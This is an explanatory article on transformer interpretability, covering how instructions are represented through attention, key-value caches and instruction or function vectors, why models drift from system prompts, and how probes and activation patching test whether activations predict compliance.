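# How transformers represent the instructions they are following, and why those instructions lose their hold

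## What happens to an instruction after a transformer reads it?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most are transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues. People control these models largely by giving them instructions in ordinary language. A developer puts instructions in a system prompt, a block of text at the start of the conversation, and expects the model to follow them until the conversation ends.

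Transformers often stop following an instruction as a conversation goes on. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. They found that LLaMA2-chat-70B strayed significantly from its prompt within eight rounds, which they called instruction drift. The prompt was still in the context, the text that the model receives as input at every step. Some process inside the network makes the model follow the instruction, and the model drifts when that process weakens or fails.

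A model whose system prompt says "answer only in French" may comply at first, then slip into English some 5,000 tokens later (a token is a word or a piece of one). In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) gave this instruction to two small Qwen2.5 chat models and made each write samples of 2,048 tokens. The smaller model, with half a billion parameters, stayed in French throughout in 31% of its samples, and the model three times its size did so in 84%. The forced length probably made the drift into English worse, since part of the late text was filler that the models produced after their story had ended. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages are not a guide to current models, but old and new transformers share the same underlying machinery.

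### From text to vectors

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers: 512 of them in the transformer of 2017, and as many as tens of thousands in large models. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, six in the original design and 96 in GPT-3. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their result to the vector and leave the earlier contents in the sum:

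$$h_t^{\,l} = h_t^{\,l-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

Here $h_t^{\,l}$ is the vector at token position $t$ after layer $l$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to. Other authors call it the hidden state. What one layer writes remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

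That persistence extends only from layer to layer at a single token position. The residual stream at position 5,000 starts from token 5,000 alone, so it initially contains no information about the system prompt beyond what can be inferred from that token, for example if it is a French word such as *donc* or *toujours*. Any other information about the prompt has to come from earlier positions through attention.

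### How attention reads earlier tokens

Each layer contains several attention heads that work side by side. A head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three matrices, which training has fixed, and so obtains three shorter vectors per token. The query belongs to the token that is gathering information. The head compares it with the key of each token it might gather from, and the value is the content that the head passes on. Vaswani and colleagues wrote the whole operation as

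$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables that hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per token. The product $QK^{\top}$ ($\top$ swaps rows and columns) contains the dot product of every query with every key. This score is high when the two vectors point the same way. Each key has $d_k$ entries, 64 in the original model, and vectors with more entries tend to give larger dot products. If the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the score has variance $d_k$, and dividing the score by $\sqrt{d_k}$ brings the variance back to 1. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores in each row and divides each result by the row's total, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

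For one token at position $t$ the formula reduces to a weighted average,

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{t,j}\, v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$ and $a_{t,j}$ is the attention weight that token $t$ gives it. The sum stops at $t$ because a causal mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, and hence its weight to zero. A last matrix converts $o_t$ to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds the result there.

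The attention weight determines how much a head reads from each token, and the value vector determines what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separable. A head at position 5,000 might give the word "French" in the system prompt a heavy weight and still change little, if the value vector there contains little that is relevant to the next word.

### What carries over to the next token

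After the final layer, the model converts the residual stream at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software samples one token using these probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then processes the new token starting from the first layer, and doesn't reuse the vector that produced the probabilities.

The keys and values do. Recomputing them for the whole text at each step would be wasteful, so the software keeps them in a store called the key-value cache, with separate entries for each layer. *BeaconKV* (2026), a method for shrinking that store, sets out the ordinary step like this (leaving aside the mask):

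$$o_{t+1} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_{t+1}\,[K \,\Vert\, k_{t+1}]^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)[V \,\Vert\, v_{t+1}]$$

$K$ and $V$ are now the cached keys and values, $d$ is the length of a key, and the double bar means "with the new row appended". The model computes a query, key and value for the new token only, then adds the new key and value to the cache.

So only the text and the cache pass from one token to the next. The model has no separate memory where it could store "goal: French" and update it as it goes. Recurrent networks do have such a memory, because they compute each hidden state from the previous one.

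Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, go further and treat the text as the only state that the model carries from one step to the next. They describe the model as a function $\mathcal{M}$ that takes a sequence of tokens $S_k$ and returns one more, so that $S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$, where $\oplus$ means "followed by". On this view, the cache only saves computation, because the model could recompute everything in it from the tokens. They compare the model to a person solving a problem at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to the board in each interval. They were describing the reasoning that models write out before an answer, but models generate every token this way. In the French case, the board has "answer only in French" at the top and 5,000 words below it, and the person has no memory of it each time they return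 to add a word.

The cached vectors are computed from the whole text, including the system prompt. By a middle layer, the residual stream at token 3,000 may already have drawn on the instruction, and the key and value stored for that token may carry some information about it. Someone who had only the French transcript, without the prompt, could not reconstruct those vectors. Token 5,000 can then pick up the instruction from token 3,000 without attending to the system prompt, a form of indirect influence called relay.

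### Why the stored instruction does not fade

Suppose the instruction ends at position 5. In the first layer, the key and value at position 5 depend on that token alone. The mask lets attention at position 5 read only positions 1 to 5, so the first layer's output there depends only on those five tokens, as do the key and value that the second layer computes from it. The same reasoning applies at every layer above, so no later token affects the keys and values at position 5. *Lexico* (2024), another work on cache compression, notes that the key and value states of preceding tokens are independent of subsequent ones. If the model starts answering in English, the stored vectors for "answer only in French" are therefore still identical to the ones it computed before it wrote its first word.

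Operators routinely compute a system prompt's vectors once and reuse them across conversations, which works because later text doesn't alter the stored vectors. *Prompt Cache* (2023) reports that caching doesn't affect accuracy in models where each position draws only on the positions before it. It also notes that some serving systems let different prompts with an identical opening share one cache.

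The argument holds only if attention is causal, the context still includes the instruction, and the cache is complete. The last condition can fail because some systems compress or trim the cache to save memory. *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (2026) notes that the cache grows with every token and becomes the largest use of memory in long contexts. Many models, including Qwen2.5, also encode position by rotating queries and keys, so the score between two tokens depends on their distance as well as their content. A query can therefore match the same key differently at a distance of 5,000 tokens than at 50, even though the instruction's stored content hasn't changed.

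If the cache is complete, erasure cannot explain the English output. Either the later tokens receive too little information from the instruction, directly or through intermediate tokens, or they receive enough and something else outweighs it.

### Four things that people call decay

Writers on instruction drift use "decay" to mean at least four different quantities, and much confusion comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about another.

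| Sense of "decay" | What a researcher measures | In the French example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the stored trace | Whether the instruction's keys and values have changed or disappeared | No loss, with a complete cache |
| Falling share of attention | The sum of the attention weights that a head gives to the instruction's tokens | Token 5,000 gives the system prompt a smaller share than token 50 did |
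| Falling influence on hidden states | How much the residual stream would differ under another instruction, with the later text held fixed | The vector at token 5,000 would be nearly the same if the prompt had asked for German |
| Falling compliance | Whether the output obeys | The answer is in English |

Li and colleagues measured attention and compliance separately. They scored compliance with small programs; the one for "Always reply in French" returns a language detector's confidence that the reply is French. They measured attention by adding up the weights on the system prompt in an attention head of LLaMA2-7B. Both fell as conversations went on, but Li and colleagues presented the causal link between them only as a hypothesis.

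Xiang measured influence on hidden states. The method follows two prompts, $x$ and $x'$, with the same continuation $c$, and takes the distance between the resulting vectors at layer $l$ after $t$ tokens:

$$\delta_l(t) = \lVert h_l(x' \circ c,\, t) - h_l(x \circ c,\, t) \rVert$$

Here $\circ$ joins the prompt to the continuation. The prompts must share a continuation, because if each were followed by its own text, a difference between the vectors might only reflect the different words.

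These quantities can change separately. An instruction's share of attention can fall simply because more tokens compete for a total fixed at 1 (attention dilution), while relay maintains its influence on the hidden states. Compliance can outlast both, and language is the best example. Xiang found that when the continuation was held fixed, the effect of a prompt's language shrank about as fast as the effect of changing a single word. But when the version of the smaller Qwen model without chat training wrote freely, the prompt's language remained detectable for longer. After 512 tokens, a simple classifier that saw only 32 tokens of output could still distinguish between prompts in different languages with 81% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Xiang's explanation is that the prompt makes the first few tokens more likely to be in its language, and every later token then continues a text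 already in that language. The evidence is thin, since it comes from only three hand-written scenes, and the prompts were written in a language but did not tell the model to use it. The language also didn't always persist. Between 4 and 11 of every 32 texts switched language partway through, mostly to Chinese, the model's dominant language, much like the slip into English.

### Where the goal might reside

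The prefrontal cortex is usually thought to keep a goal active through sustained firing. A transformer has no obvious counterpart to this, but there are four plausible candidates.

The simplest account is that an instruction such as "answer only in French" persists as stored keys and values, which the model looks up again through attention as it processes each new token. If so, compliance should fail when attention to those keys and values weakens.

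Or the model may condense the instruction into a summary vector at one position, where later tokens can read it. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, looked for such a vector at the instruction's last token and found activations that carry enough information to set the task. They call these activations instruction vectors.

The goal might also be represented in the residual stream at the current token, say position 5,000, where it makes the next word more likely to be French. The model would have to rebuild this representation for every token from whatever information attention supplies.

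Finally, the text already written affects what the model writes next. After 4,000 tokens of French, the model is likely to continue in French anyway, so the instruction to use French may have little further effect. If so, a long English quotation from the user could be enough to switch the model to English, even with the system prompt intact.

Several of these could be true together, or in turn. The instruction might govern the first sentence and the accumulated French everything after it.

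### How researchers tell the candidates apart

Much of the evidence concerns directions in activation space, the space of all the vectors that a residual stream could hold. A direction is a line in this space along which some property varies. For example, the further a vector lies along one direction, the stronger the model's tendency to write in French.

To find out whether a layer contains such information, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, regards this gap between the probe and the original model as a main limitation of the method. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of refusal, where a successful probe shows that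 refusal can be decoded from a layer but not that the layer computes it. Probes for drift can also mislead because a probe for "French" at position 5,000 may succeed because the preceding text is French, whether or not the model still represents the instruction.

Activation patching tests what causes a model's output by copying activations from one run into another and observing whether the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe how patching from an Italian version of "The Colosseum is in" into the English sentence shows where the model stores the language of the prompt. For the system prompt, one could run the model with "answer only in French" and again with "answer only in German", then copy activations at a chosen layer and position from the French run into the German one. If the output turns French, those activations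 were sufficient. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether they were necessary. The two tests can disagree because, if either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, restoring one brings it back but disabling one changes nothing. Patching also tests only what differs between the two prompts. Comparing French with German would miss any component that handles "answer in the language specified", because that part of the instruction is the same in both runs.

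Steering means changing activations or attention while the model runs to change what it does, most simply by adding a multiple of some direction to the residual stream. It can show that a direction is able to push behaviour one way, but it often fails. Joshi and colleagues cite directions that a probe reads accurately but that do not reliably change behaviour when added. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) offers several possible reasons. Steering may move the activations outside the range that later layers received in training, the direction may be entangled with other properties, or the right strength may vary between inputs. Even when steering works, it may not explain the original behaviour. Suppose a model that was answering in French slips into English, and adding a French direction at token 5,000 brings the French back. This shows that the direction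 can produce French, but the direction may never have weakened. The slip may have had another cause, such as a long English passage that the user had pasted in. To show that the direction had weakened, the experimenter would have to measure it before the slip.

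## Does the model form a compact summary of the instruction?

Researchers first found compact task summaries in prompts that contained no instruction at all. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model can continue with "Yellow". It infers the task from the worked examples, an ability known as in-context learning. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that the model does this in two stages. The early layers compress the examples $S$ into a single vector $\theta(S)$, the task vector, and the later layers apply it to the query $x$, here "Corn":

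$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\,\theta(S))$$

$T$ is the transformer reading examples and query together, and $f$ is the same transformer reading the query alone, with the task vector inserted.

To test this with a vector that did not depend on the query, they ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy query such as "Plum", and saved the residual stream at the final arrow in a middle layer. Then they ran it on "Corn →" alone, so that it could not attend to the examples, and overwrote the arrow's vector with the saved one. Over 18 tasks with one-token answers, this kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reached with the examples present. Without the examples or the vector, the models' accuracy was 10–20%.

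Hendel and colleagues also tested vectors that conflicted with the examples in the prompt. In one test, the prompt showed verbs changing from present to past tense, while the inserted vector came from examples of the gerund ("go" to "going"). The model produced the gerund 95% of the time, although every later layer could still attend to the past-tense examples. For two other pairs of tasks, the output matched the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. So by the middle layers, the model had largely stopped using the examples in its prompt.

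The model predicts its answer from the arrow token, so a task vector represents the goal at the current token. It does not show whether some earlier token holds a summary that later tokens can read.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that deliver the task information. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for one task. Next they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed any task, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they kept the ten with the largest average effect (the set $\mathcal{A}$) and summed their average outputs for task $t$ into a function vector:

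$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}$$

Adding this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way up the network, in prompts with no examples, raised accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These figures count only queries that the model answered correctly when it had ten examples. The effect dropped sharply when the vector was added in late layers. That suggests the vector triggers further computation in the layers above it, since a vector that simply favoured certain words should also work when added late.

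The antonym vector worked in ordinary prose too. After the words "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave an antonym 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it. But Todd and colleagues added the vector again at each new token, so this experiment can't show whether the effect of adding it once would last.

How a model builds such a vector is less clear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a linear combination, or weighted sum, of the examples. An instruction has no examples to combine, so it might not have produced a comparable vector.

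### Instructions and examples use different heads

The model does form a compact summary of the instruction. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, applied the function-vector method to short instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". An instruction has no example answers to shuffle, so they replaced it with text that carried no information about the task: token sequences about as probable as the instruction, natural text, or instructions for other tasks. The resulting vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. This surprised them. They had expected the representation to be too diffuse to extract from a few attention heads, because people can word the same task in so many ways.

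The vector from instructions was more diffuse than the one from examples, and individual attention heads had smaller effects. Of the 20 most important heads for instructions and the 20 most important for examples, only seven were the same in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone. In some models, adding one vector twice did about as well, so some of the gain came from adding a stronger signal.

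The earlier results on examples only partly carry over to instructions. A detector built on the heads that matter for examples would miss most of the heads that matter for instructions. Davidson and colleagues still took their vectors from the last token of the prompt, which comes after the query and just before the model answers.

### A summary at the instruction's last token

Bigoulaeva and colleagues looked earlier in the prompt, asking whether a model processes an instruction "just in time", together with the query, or "eagerly", before it reads the query. If it works eagerly, the instruction's last token, usually a full stop, should hold a summary. The causal mask prevents anything at that position from depending on the query.

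Their main tasks came in pairs that used the same query with different instructions. In one pair, the model had to give either the antonym or the comparative form of an adjective. In another, it had to give an animal's typical colour or say whether the animal can fly. Because the query was the same, any difference in the answer had to come from the instruction. They added four tasks from the benchmark BIG-bench, including spotting sarcasm and counting objects. They tested OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, each in three versions. The first was the pretrained base model, the second had also been fine-tuned on example responses (supervised fine-tuning), and the third had then been trained on comparisons between better and worse responses (preference optimization).

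The experiment was a form of activation patching:

1. Run the model on instruction and query, and save the residual stream at the instruction's last token in one or two layers.
2. Run it on a filler token followed by the query, with no instruction.
3. In that second run, overwrite the filler token's vector with the saved one at the same layers, and see whether the correct answer moves up the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

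The main score was the reciprocal rank of the answer, which is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/10 for tenth.

The improvements clustered in particular layers, which is the evidence for a localised summary formed before the query, but they were small. On the contrasting tasks, the 1B models gained at most 0.17, roughly the effect of moving the answer from far down the list to first place in one sample out of six. On the BIG-bench tasks, the fine-tuned 1B models gained at most 0.01. The full stop evidently holds some usable information about the task, but these figures are far from showing that it could replace the instruction.

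For each task they also generated about 200 rephrasings of the instruction and compared the vectors at the last token. A linear classifier could tell the tasks apart with over 98% accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the patching because the classifier may be detecting shared vocabulary. Most rewordings of the antonym instruction, for example, probably mention antonyms or opposites.

### Why patching one layer can miss a cause

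Some pairs of layers had a larger effect together than their separate effects added up to, which Bigoulaeva and colleagues call superadditivity. In symbols, for layers $i$ and $j$ with causal effect $f$:

$$f(x_i \cup x_j) \ge f(x_i) + f(x_j)$$

Suppose the correct answer starts in 20th place, for a score of 1/20, or 0.05. Patching layer 4 alone lifts it to 10th place, a gain of 0.05, and patching layer 8 alone does the same. Patching both lifts it to second place, a gain of 0.45. A researcher who patched one layer at a time and added the gains would get 0.10, missing more than three quarters of the combined effect. If the researcher ignored every layer with a gain below 0.10, the explanation would include neither layer. But if the researcher started with both layers patched and removed either one, the score would fall by 0.40, and each layer would seem responsible for nearly all of the 0.45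 gain.

The clearest real case is the flying task in the 1B base model. Patching layers 4 and 8 together gave the gain of 0.17, while no single layer gave more than 0.05. The architecture may explain this, because the query tokens read from the filler position at every layer. A patch at layer 8 comes too late for what they read at lower layers. A patch at layer 4 reaches those lower layers, but the layers above it then run without the rest of the instruction. Patching both gives the query tokens something close to the original at two stages.

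The paper's claim of superadditivity for all its models and tasks is too strong. In the fine-tuned 1B model, layer 3 alone gave a gain of 0.14 on antonyms, and no pair of layers did better. Adding layer 2 reduced the gain to 0.10. The significance tests don't resolve this because they seem to contain a scaling error. One recurring t-statistic, −4,901, is exactly the result of testing 99 successes in 100 samples, a share of 0.99, against 50 instead of 0.5.

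The score itself can also produce superadditivity, because moving from tenth place to fifth adds 0.1, while moving from second to first adds 0.5. Two patches that each gave the answer the same boost before ranking could therefore look as if they reinforced each other. The 0.17 is still a real joint effect, but it may be weaker evidence of how the layers interact than the inequality suggests.

### How the summary might select a pathway

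Patching components one by one is misleading if their effects don't add up. Bigoulaeva and colleagues therefore traced information through the 1B models without changing any activations. For a given input, each layer's feed-forward part behaves like a fixed matrix, so the computation is a sum of paths, each leading from one input token to the output. There are too many paths to check them all, so they followed each head only to the token it attended to most, and kept only the paths that placed the correct answer in the top 100.

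The instruction's last token generally started more of these paths than any other token. The exception was the flying task, which has a two-sentence instruction. The first sentence asks whether the animal can fly, and the second tells the model to print "yes" or "no". In that task, the first full stop started the most paths, and the instruction is already complete enough to act on at that point. Perhaps the model summarises each sentence as it ends. A long system prompt would then leave a series of partial summaries with no single vector for the whole, though the experiments included no prompt of that kind.

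They then compared which heads took part in the paths from the last token. For antonyms, comparatives and colours, the pattern was nearly identical in layers 0 to 3 and diverged in later layers. They take this to mean that the early layers build the summary in the same way for every task, and that its content determines which later heads process the query. They call instruction vectors "circuit selectors", where a circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. This fits the earlier finding that function vectors stop working when added after the layers that would have responded to them. One weakness of the tracing is that a head's largest attention weight can fall on a token whose value vector contributes little.

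According to the paper's introduction, a pretrained model can already form these summaries, but only instruction tuning enables them to select circuits. The claim in the results section is more cautious: post-training refines representations that exist in every version. The patching results are also mixed. Among the 7B models, the tuned versions gained more than the base model, but on the flying task the 1B model's gain fell from 0.17 in the base version to 0.05 after fine-tuning and 0.04 after preference optimization.

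Davidson and colleagues found that instruction vectors in OLMo-2 7B became more effective after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference optimization. They also added vectors from tuned models to the corresponding base models. In three base models, accuracy came close to what the vectors achieved in the tuned versions, although the Llama-3.2 models showed little or no benefit. So the later layers of some base models can already carry out a task when they receive the right vector. At least in those models, tuning seems to help mainly by improving how the model produces that vector from an instruction.

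### Does the summary still work later?

Bigoulaeva and colleagues used instructions of one or two sentences, put the query straight after them and looked at one token of the answer. They did not test whether the summary still works after thousands of tokens. The keys and values at the full stop would still be in the cache, but we don't know whether a token at position 5,000 still attends to them or, if it does, whether they still select the right circuit.

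The closest test of persistence used worked examples rather than instructions. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) took activations from various tokens in a prompt of questions and answers, mainly in pretrained Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. A linear classifier could identify the task almost perfectly from any of the formatting tokens they tried. Yet for most tasks, only a vector from the colon just before an answer could make the model perform the task when transferred to a prompt without examples. Vectors from the other tokens produced almost no correct answers.

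How long a transferred vector kept working depended on the task. A single insertion supported the full output on some tasks that repeated one operation, such as finding an antonym for each of three words, or that rearranged a whole list. On other tasks, accuracy fell with each successive word. When the prompt combined different tasks, the vector at the colon covered only the first, and information about the next task appeared at the comma before its answer. The outputs were only a few words long, so the drop in accuracy happened over a handful of tokens.

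This just-in-time pattern could coexist with the eager summaries in OLMo-2, although the two seem to conflict. A model might leave a weak summary at the end of an instruction, then use it and the rest of the prompt to build a stronger representation whenever it needs to act. The effect sizes suggest this, since gains at the instruction's full stop were at most 0.17 in the 1B models, while effects just before an answer reached 80–90% of normal accuracy. The comparison is loose because the studies used different scores, models and prompts. If this explanation is right, a model told to answer in French would have to rebuild an effective representation of that goal repeatedly, and could fail to do so at token 5,000 even with the original summary intact.

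Some instructions also require information that no summary made at the start could contain. "Answer only in French" takes up a few tokens, which the model can look up at any time. "Stop after the tenth question" also requires a count that changes as the conversation goes on. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) studies this second kind of summary, which depends on every step and isn't recorded in any single token. It tests counting and finds that models can count only up to a limit. Letting them reason first gave no median improvement across 77 matched comparisons, but the same models could handle much longer inputs when the running value had a name.

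## Can a model's activations predict whether it will comply?

An instruction vector carries information about which task to perform, but activations could encode that without encoding whether the model will perform the task correctly, or the reverse. A probe that can distinguish "answer only in French" from "answer only in German" identifies the instruction. To predict compliance, a probe would have to distinguish responses that stay in French from those that slip into English under the same instruction.

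Experiments with robots show that a model's success at following an instruction can be only loosely connected to how well probes decode the instruction's target from its activations. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) tested two models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. It used probes to predict the instructed target from each model's activations for the first image, then had each model attempt each of 36 instructions 20 times. The models tended to succeed more often on instructions that the probes decoded better. But the difference between the two models' probe accuracy on an instruction had a correlation of only 0.36 with the difference in their success (p = 0.081).

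A model can also represent a property of a request without acting on it. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found one direction for whether a request was harmful and another for the change that accompanies a refusal. The two were almost perpendicular at every layer, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). That helps explain how the model could detect harm in all its languages but refuse unevenly across them.

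### A direction that predicts compliance

In *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction in a model's activations that predicts compliance before the model writes anything. They chose five types of instruction from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a simple program can check: include certain keywords, avoid certain keywords, use a word a minimum number of times, end with an exact phrase, and include a minimum number of placeholders such as "[name]". They paired every type with the same 100 tasks, such as writing a résumé or a joke about programmers, so that the probe couldn't confuse differences between tasks with differences in compliance.

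They used four chat models: Llama-2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini. For each response they saved the model's activations at three positions: the end of the prompt, where the model is about to produce its first token, the middle of the response, and its end. They did this at three layers, which were layers 14, 26 and 32 in every model except the larger Llama. The probe gave each activation $h$ a score

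$$s(h) = w^{\top}h + b$$

and training pushed the score up for responses that passed the check and down for those that failed. The vector $w$ is the direction they were looking for. They evaluated it with the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Probes trained on 70 tasks and tested on the other 30 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 at the end of the prompt in the earliest of the three layers. The scores were 0.54 to 0.58 halfway through the response and 0.72 to 0.86 at the end of the response. Probes trained on four instruction types and tested on the fifth scored only 0.50 to 0.56 at the end of the prompt.

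A larger set of 23 types did no better, with averages between 0.44 and 0.57. Some individual scores were extreme, such as 0.94 for Mistral on punctuation and 0.12 for the larger Llama on language. But the models obeyed only 6% and 10% of those instructions, respectively, and with about 20 tasks per type, these scores must be based on one or two successes.

Heo and colleagues conclude that a model's activations before it starts to write may predict whether it will comply, although no single direction in them does so for every type of instruction.

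### The probe may only recognise the type of instruction

A simpler explanation is that the probe identified the type of instruction, since some types were far easier than others. The smaller Llama followed 86% of the instructions to repeat a word but only 19% of those to avoid certain keywords. A probe could score well from the type alone, with no information about whether a particular response would succeed.

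How well it could do follows from the success rates that Heo and colleagues report. Let $p_i$ be the success rate for type $i$, and give every prompt the success rate of its type as its score. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\sum_i p_i\left[\sum_{j:\,p_j<p_i}(1-p_j)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p_i)\right]}{\sum_i p_i\,\sum_j(1-p_j)}$$

The denominator counts all pairs of one success and one failure. The numerator counts the pairs in which the success comes from the easier type. Pairs from the same type are ties and count half.

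| Model | Probe on unseen tasks | Type of instruction alone | Probe on an unseen type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

In every model, predicting compliance from the instruction type alone would score slightly higher than the probe did. This comparison assumes that one probe covered all five types, as the paper seems to describe. If the probe was recognising the instruction type, that would also explain why it failed on unseen types. When every instruction in a test set has the same type, the type can't distinguish compliance from non-compliance, so the probe's score should fall to about 0.5.

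The probe may have detected more than the instruction type. Scoring it on unseen tasks within each type would show whether it did. Heo and colleagues also raised success rates by two to six percentage points by moving activations along the probe's direction, so that direction may affect behaviour. But the probe's scores of 0.74 to 0.88 are, on their own, weak evidence that a model represents whether it will comply.

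### Why the direction follows the wording

Heo and colleagues place their direction in the "input embedding space", a confusing name because "input embeddings" usually means the vectors that tokens have before the first layer. Their vectors come from layer 14 or above at the end of the prompt, where attention has already combined the instruction with the task. The direction therefore belongs to the model's processed representation of the whole prompt.

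To find out what the direction represents, they took 20 prompts that banned certain keywords and altered them in three ways: swapping in a task that should be more familiar to the model, shortening the list of keywords to make the instruction easier, or rewording the prompt while keeping its meaning. For each alteration, they averaged the activations of five altered versions, subtracted the activation of the original, and compared the difference with the direction. In both Llama-2 models, the difference from rewording aligned more closely with the direction than the differences from the other two changes.

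One would expect this if the probe recognises types of instruction. The successes came mostly from prompts with phrases like "make sure to include", and many of the failures from prompts with "do not include", so a direction that separates successes from failures would respond to that wording. Shortening a list of keywords changes little of the sentence, and a new task should matter little because every type of instruction was paired with the same tasks.

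Heo and colleagues conclude more broadly that sensitivity to phrasing explains why models fail at clear instructions and why rewording a prompt can help. Their test doesn't show this, because it measured how the activations moved, not whether the reworded prompts succeeded more often. It also covered only one type of instruction. Their example of rewording changes the meaning slightly, too. The original request was to include four keywords, but the reworded one was to include the words "coding, Python, computer, or experience", which could be satisfied by including just one.

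Other directions depend on wording too. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studied probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The usual method takes the average activation on prompts that announce a test and subtracts the average on prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and built a direction from each of the 36 combinations. Two directions built from the same wording but different test items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions built from different wordings had a similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. A direction found with one phrasing of "answer only in French" may therefore fit that phrasing much better than it fits the instruction.

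### One direction or many?

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, asked whether models have a general representation of satisfying a constraint. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B on nine tasks, including writing a sentence of a given length, leaving out a word, producing valid JSON, and writing in a given tone or on a given topic. They trained specialist probes for each task and general probes on all nine together, to separate right responses from wrong ones.

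The general probes had an average accuracy of 0.63 in Qwen, 0.68 in Gemma and 0.72 in Llama. The specialist probes averaged 0.71, 0.75 and 0.76, which is four to eight points higher. Both sets of averages include positions before the response, where accuracy was near 0.5, so they understate the probes' accuracy at other positions. The small gap is also weak evidence of a shared direction, since a general probe could have learned several unrelated directions and added them together.

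Testing a specialist probe on another task is more informative. Some probes transferred well, such as Llama's topic probe, which reached 0.78 to 0.87 on sentiment and on leaving out a word, but most transferred poorly. Rocchetti and Ferrara also removed from the activations everything that one probe relied on, then retested the others. A few lost accuracy, but removing the general probe's information barely affected most specialists. They call these dependencies causal, but they measured the effect of the removal only on other probes, not on what the model wrote.

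They present these results as a challenge to the idea of a single instruction-following dimension, which they attribute partly to Heo and colleagues. But the two papers largely agree, because Heo and colleagues' direction had already failed on new types of instruction. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, found a similar pattern in probes for whether a text breaks a rule. Directions transferred within regulatory cases and within safety data, but their scores fell to 0.55 and 0.48 when transferred between the two. The evidence so far favours several directions, each covering a group of related instructions.

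### Does the model plan to comply?

Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models monitor constraints while writing but do not plan to satisfy them beforehand. Their probes stayed near 0.5 on the formatting tokens between the prompt and the response, rose sharply once the response began, and held at 0.85 to 0.95 until it ended.

Their appendix on the datasets undermines the second half of that claim. Rocchetti and Ferrara collected a fixed set of responses, written by four language models or taken from existing text collections, and ran each prompt with its response through the probed model in a single pass. The probed models therefore didn't generate any responses during the experiment. For wrong responses, Rocchetti and Ferrara used correct answers to a different version of the same task. For example, a correct 20-word sentence became a wrong answer to a prompt that asked for five words.

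Each prompt therefore came with right and wrong responses in roughly equal numbers. The causal mask prevents activations before the response from depending on it, so they are identical in both cases. If $x$ is the prompt, $h(x)$ an activation before the response, and $y = 1$ means that the response is right, then

$$P(y=1 \mid h(x)) = P(y=1 \mid x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}$$

No probe could do better than chance there, even if the model had a perfect plan for its answer. The 0.5 is a result of how the dataset was built, so it isn't evidence about planning.

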